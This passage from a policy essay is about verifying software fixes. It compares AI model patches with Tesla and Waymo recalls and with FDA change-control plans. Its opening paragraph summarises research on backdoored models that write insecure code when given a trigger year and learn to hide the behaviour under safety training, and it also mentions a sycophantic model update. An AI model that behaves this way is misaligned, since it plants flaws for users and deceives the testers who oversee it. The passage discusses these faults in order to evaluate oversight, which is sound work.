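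Safety training can also leave a fault in place while making it harder to find. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The fault survived ordinary safety training. When the researchers trained the models on examples that provoked the bad behavior, the models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely and behaved well when it was absent. The experiment shows that a tester who uses the same kinds of conversation as the engineers could pass a model that still fails in other kinds, though it doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

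Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to have a longer-lasting effect. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without certain biology texts resisted 10,000 steps of later training on such material. But this method requires training a new model from scratch, which is too slow for an urgent repair. It also suits dangerous topics better than manners of speaking, because a developer can filter out texts about pathogens, but flattery and agreement occur in almost every kind of writing.

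The main threat to a patch on a hosted model is the provider's own next update, so the provider should rerun its old tests after every update. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can undo the patch, so a developer that publishes a repaired version should test how well the repair survives ordinary fine-tuning. The developer should not describe the danger as removed if fine-tuning easily brings it back.

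### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Car regulators already deal with faults that manufacturers fix with software updates. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls a car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

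Tesla's remedy was a five-part update. It enlarged the warnings in two car models, applied stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a simpler way to activate the system, to reduce confusion about which functions were on.

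On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla in May, gives the details:

- Twenty cars had crashed with the update installed. The crashes were of the same three types that NHTSA had investigated before the recall.
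- When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between old and new software in when the warnings began.
- The simpler activation method was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change the setting while driving.
- Tesla had later changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring, and had released other updates for related crashes without including them in the recall.

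Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because it could have prevented many others. NHTSA therefore asked how many miles cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update, and how many warnings drivers had received. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the activation change would prevent, and whether it had tested that change with human participants.

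More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate, 98.8 percent, would be exceptionally high for a recall of a household product such as a toaster, but it measures only how many cars received the update, not whether the update removed the defect.

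In July 2026 NHTSA also closed an inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. Reports of the problem fell from 300 when the inquiry began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The long decline is encouraging, although owners may also stop reporting a problem they have got used to. A provider can't treat a closed inquiry as proof of safety. When NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their parked cars, it noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, according to *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature* (2026).

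Waymo's robotaxis are a closer parallel to a hosted model because Waymo owns every car and can update them all. Some of the cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing. Every affected car had already received new software when Waymo filed its recall in December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo believed its November 17 update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

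On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy too, because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the update. The failure rate could still have fallen if Waymo's cars encountered many more school buses after the update than before it, so, as with Tesla, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars were in situations where they could fail.

A comparable inquiry into a chat model would require the provider to report, week by week, how many relevant conversations each version handled and how many contained the fault. The provider would have to state in advance how much improvement it expected, and list any other changes made in the same period. If users could switch the protection off, it would also have to explain why it allowed this and report how many did. If a provider shortens the model's memory and retrains it in the same week, it can't tell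 from a lower failure rate which change helped, and engineers might later reverse the one that did.

### Approving changes in advance

NHTSA usually examines a software remedy after the manufacturer has released it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for some future changes to a medical device, and the tests for them, before the device goes on sale. Congress authorized these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

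In the plan, the company first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps the same intended use. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new review.

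For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the previous version did on a set of scans the engineers never used for training. If a version finds fewer, the company can't release it under the plan.

If a therapy chat model counts as a medical device, a plan of this kind might allow the company to retrain it to recognize more ways of expressing suicidal thoughts. Each new version would need 3,000 clean tests on new crisis conversations and could refuse no more than 2 percent of a set of harmless questions. The plan would not cover a romantic personality or a new type of memory, so the company would have to go back to the FDA before adding either.

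Such a plan would stop a company from choosing its tests after seeing the results, but it would not protect users from a fault that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan that listed only its existing tests would have let the update through. A plan should therefore also require a gradual release, monitoring of real use and a rollback if an unexpected problem appears.

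The approach is harder to apply to a general chat model. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific, testable changes, but a provider may retrain a general model to improve coding, conversation and factual accuracy at once. A legislature could require advance approval only for changes that affect the riskiest uses, such as companionship or conversations about suicide. Even then, a provider that retrained its model only to write better code would have to repeat the crisis tests, because the same weights serve every use.

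A small therapy company that uses another company's model through an API can follow its plan only if the model stays the same between tests. It would need a fixed snapshot and a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before retiring the snapshot. The company would need enough notice to test a replacement and, if the plan didn't cover the change, to get the change approved.
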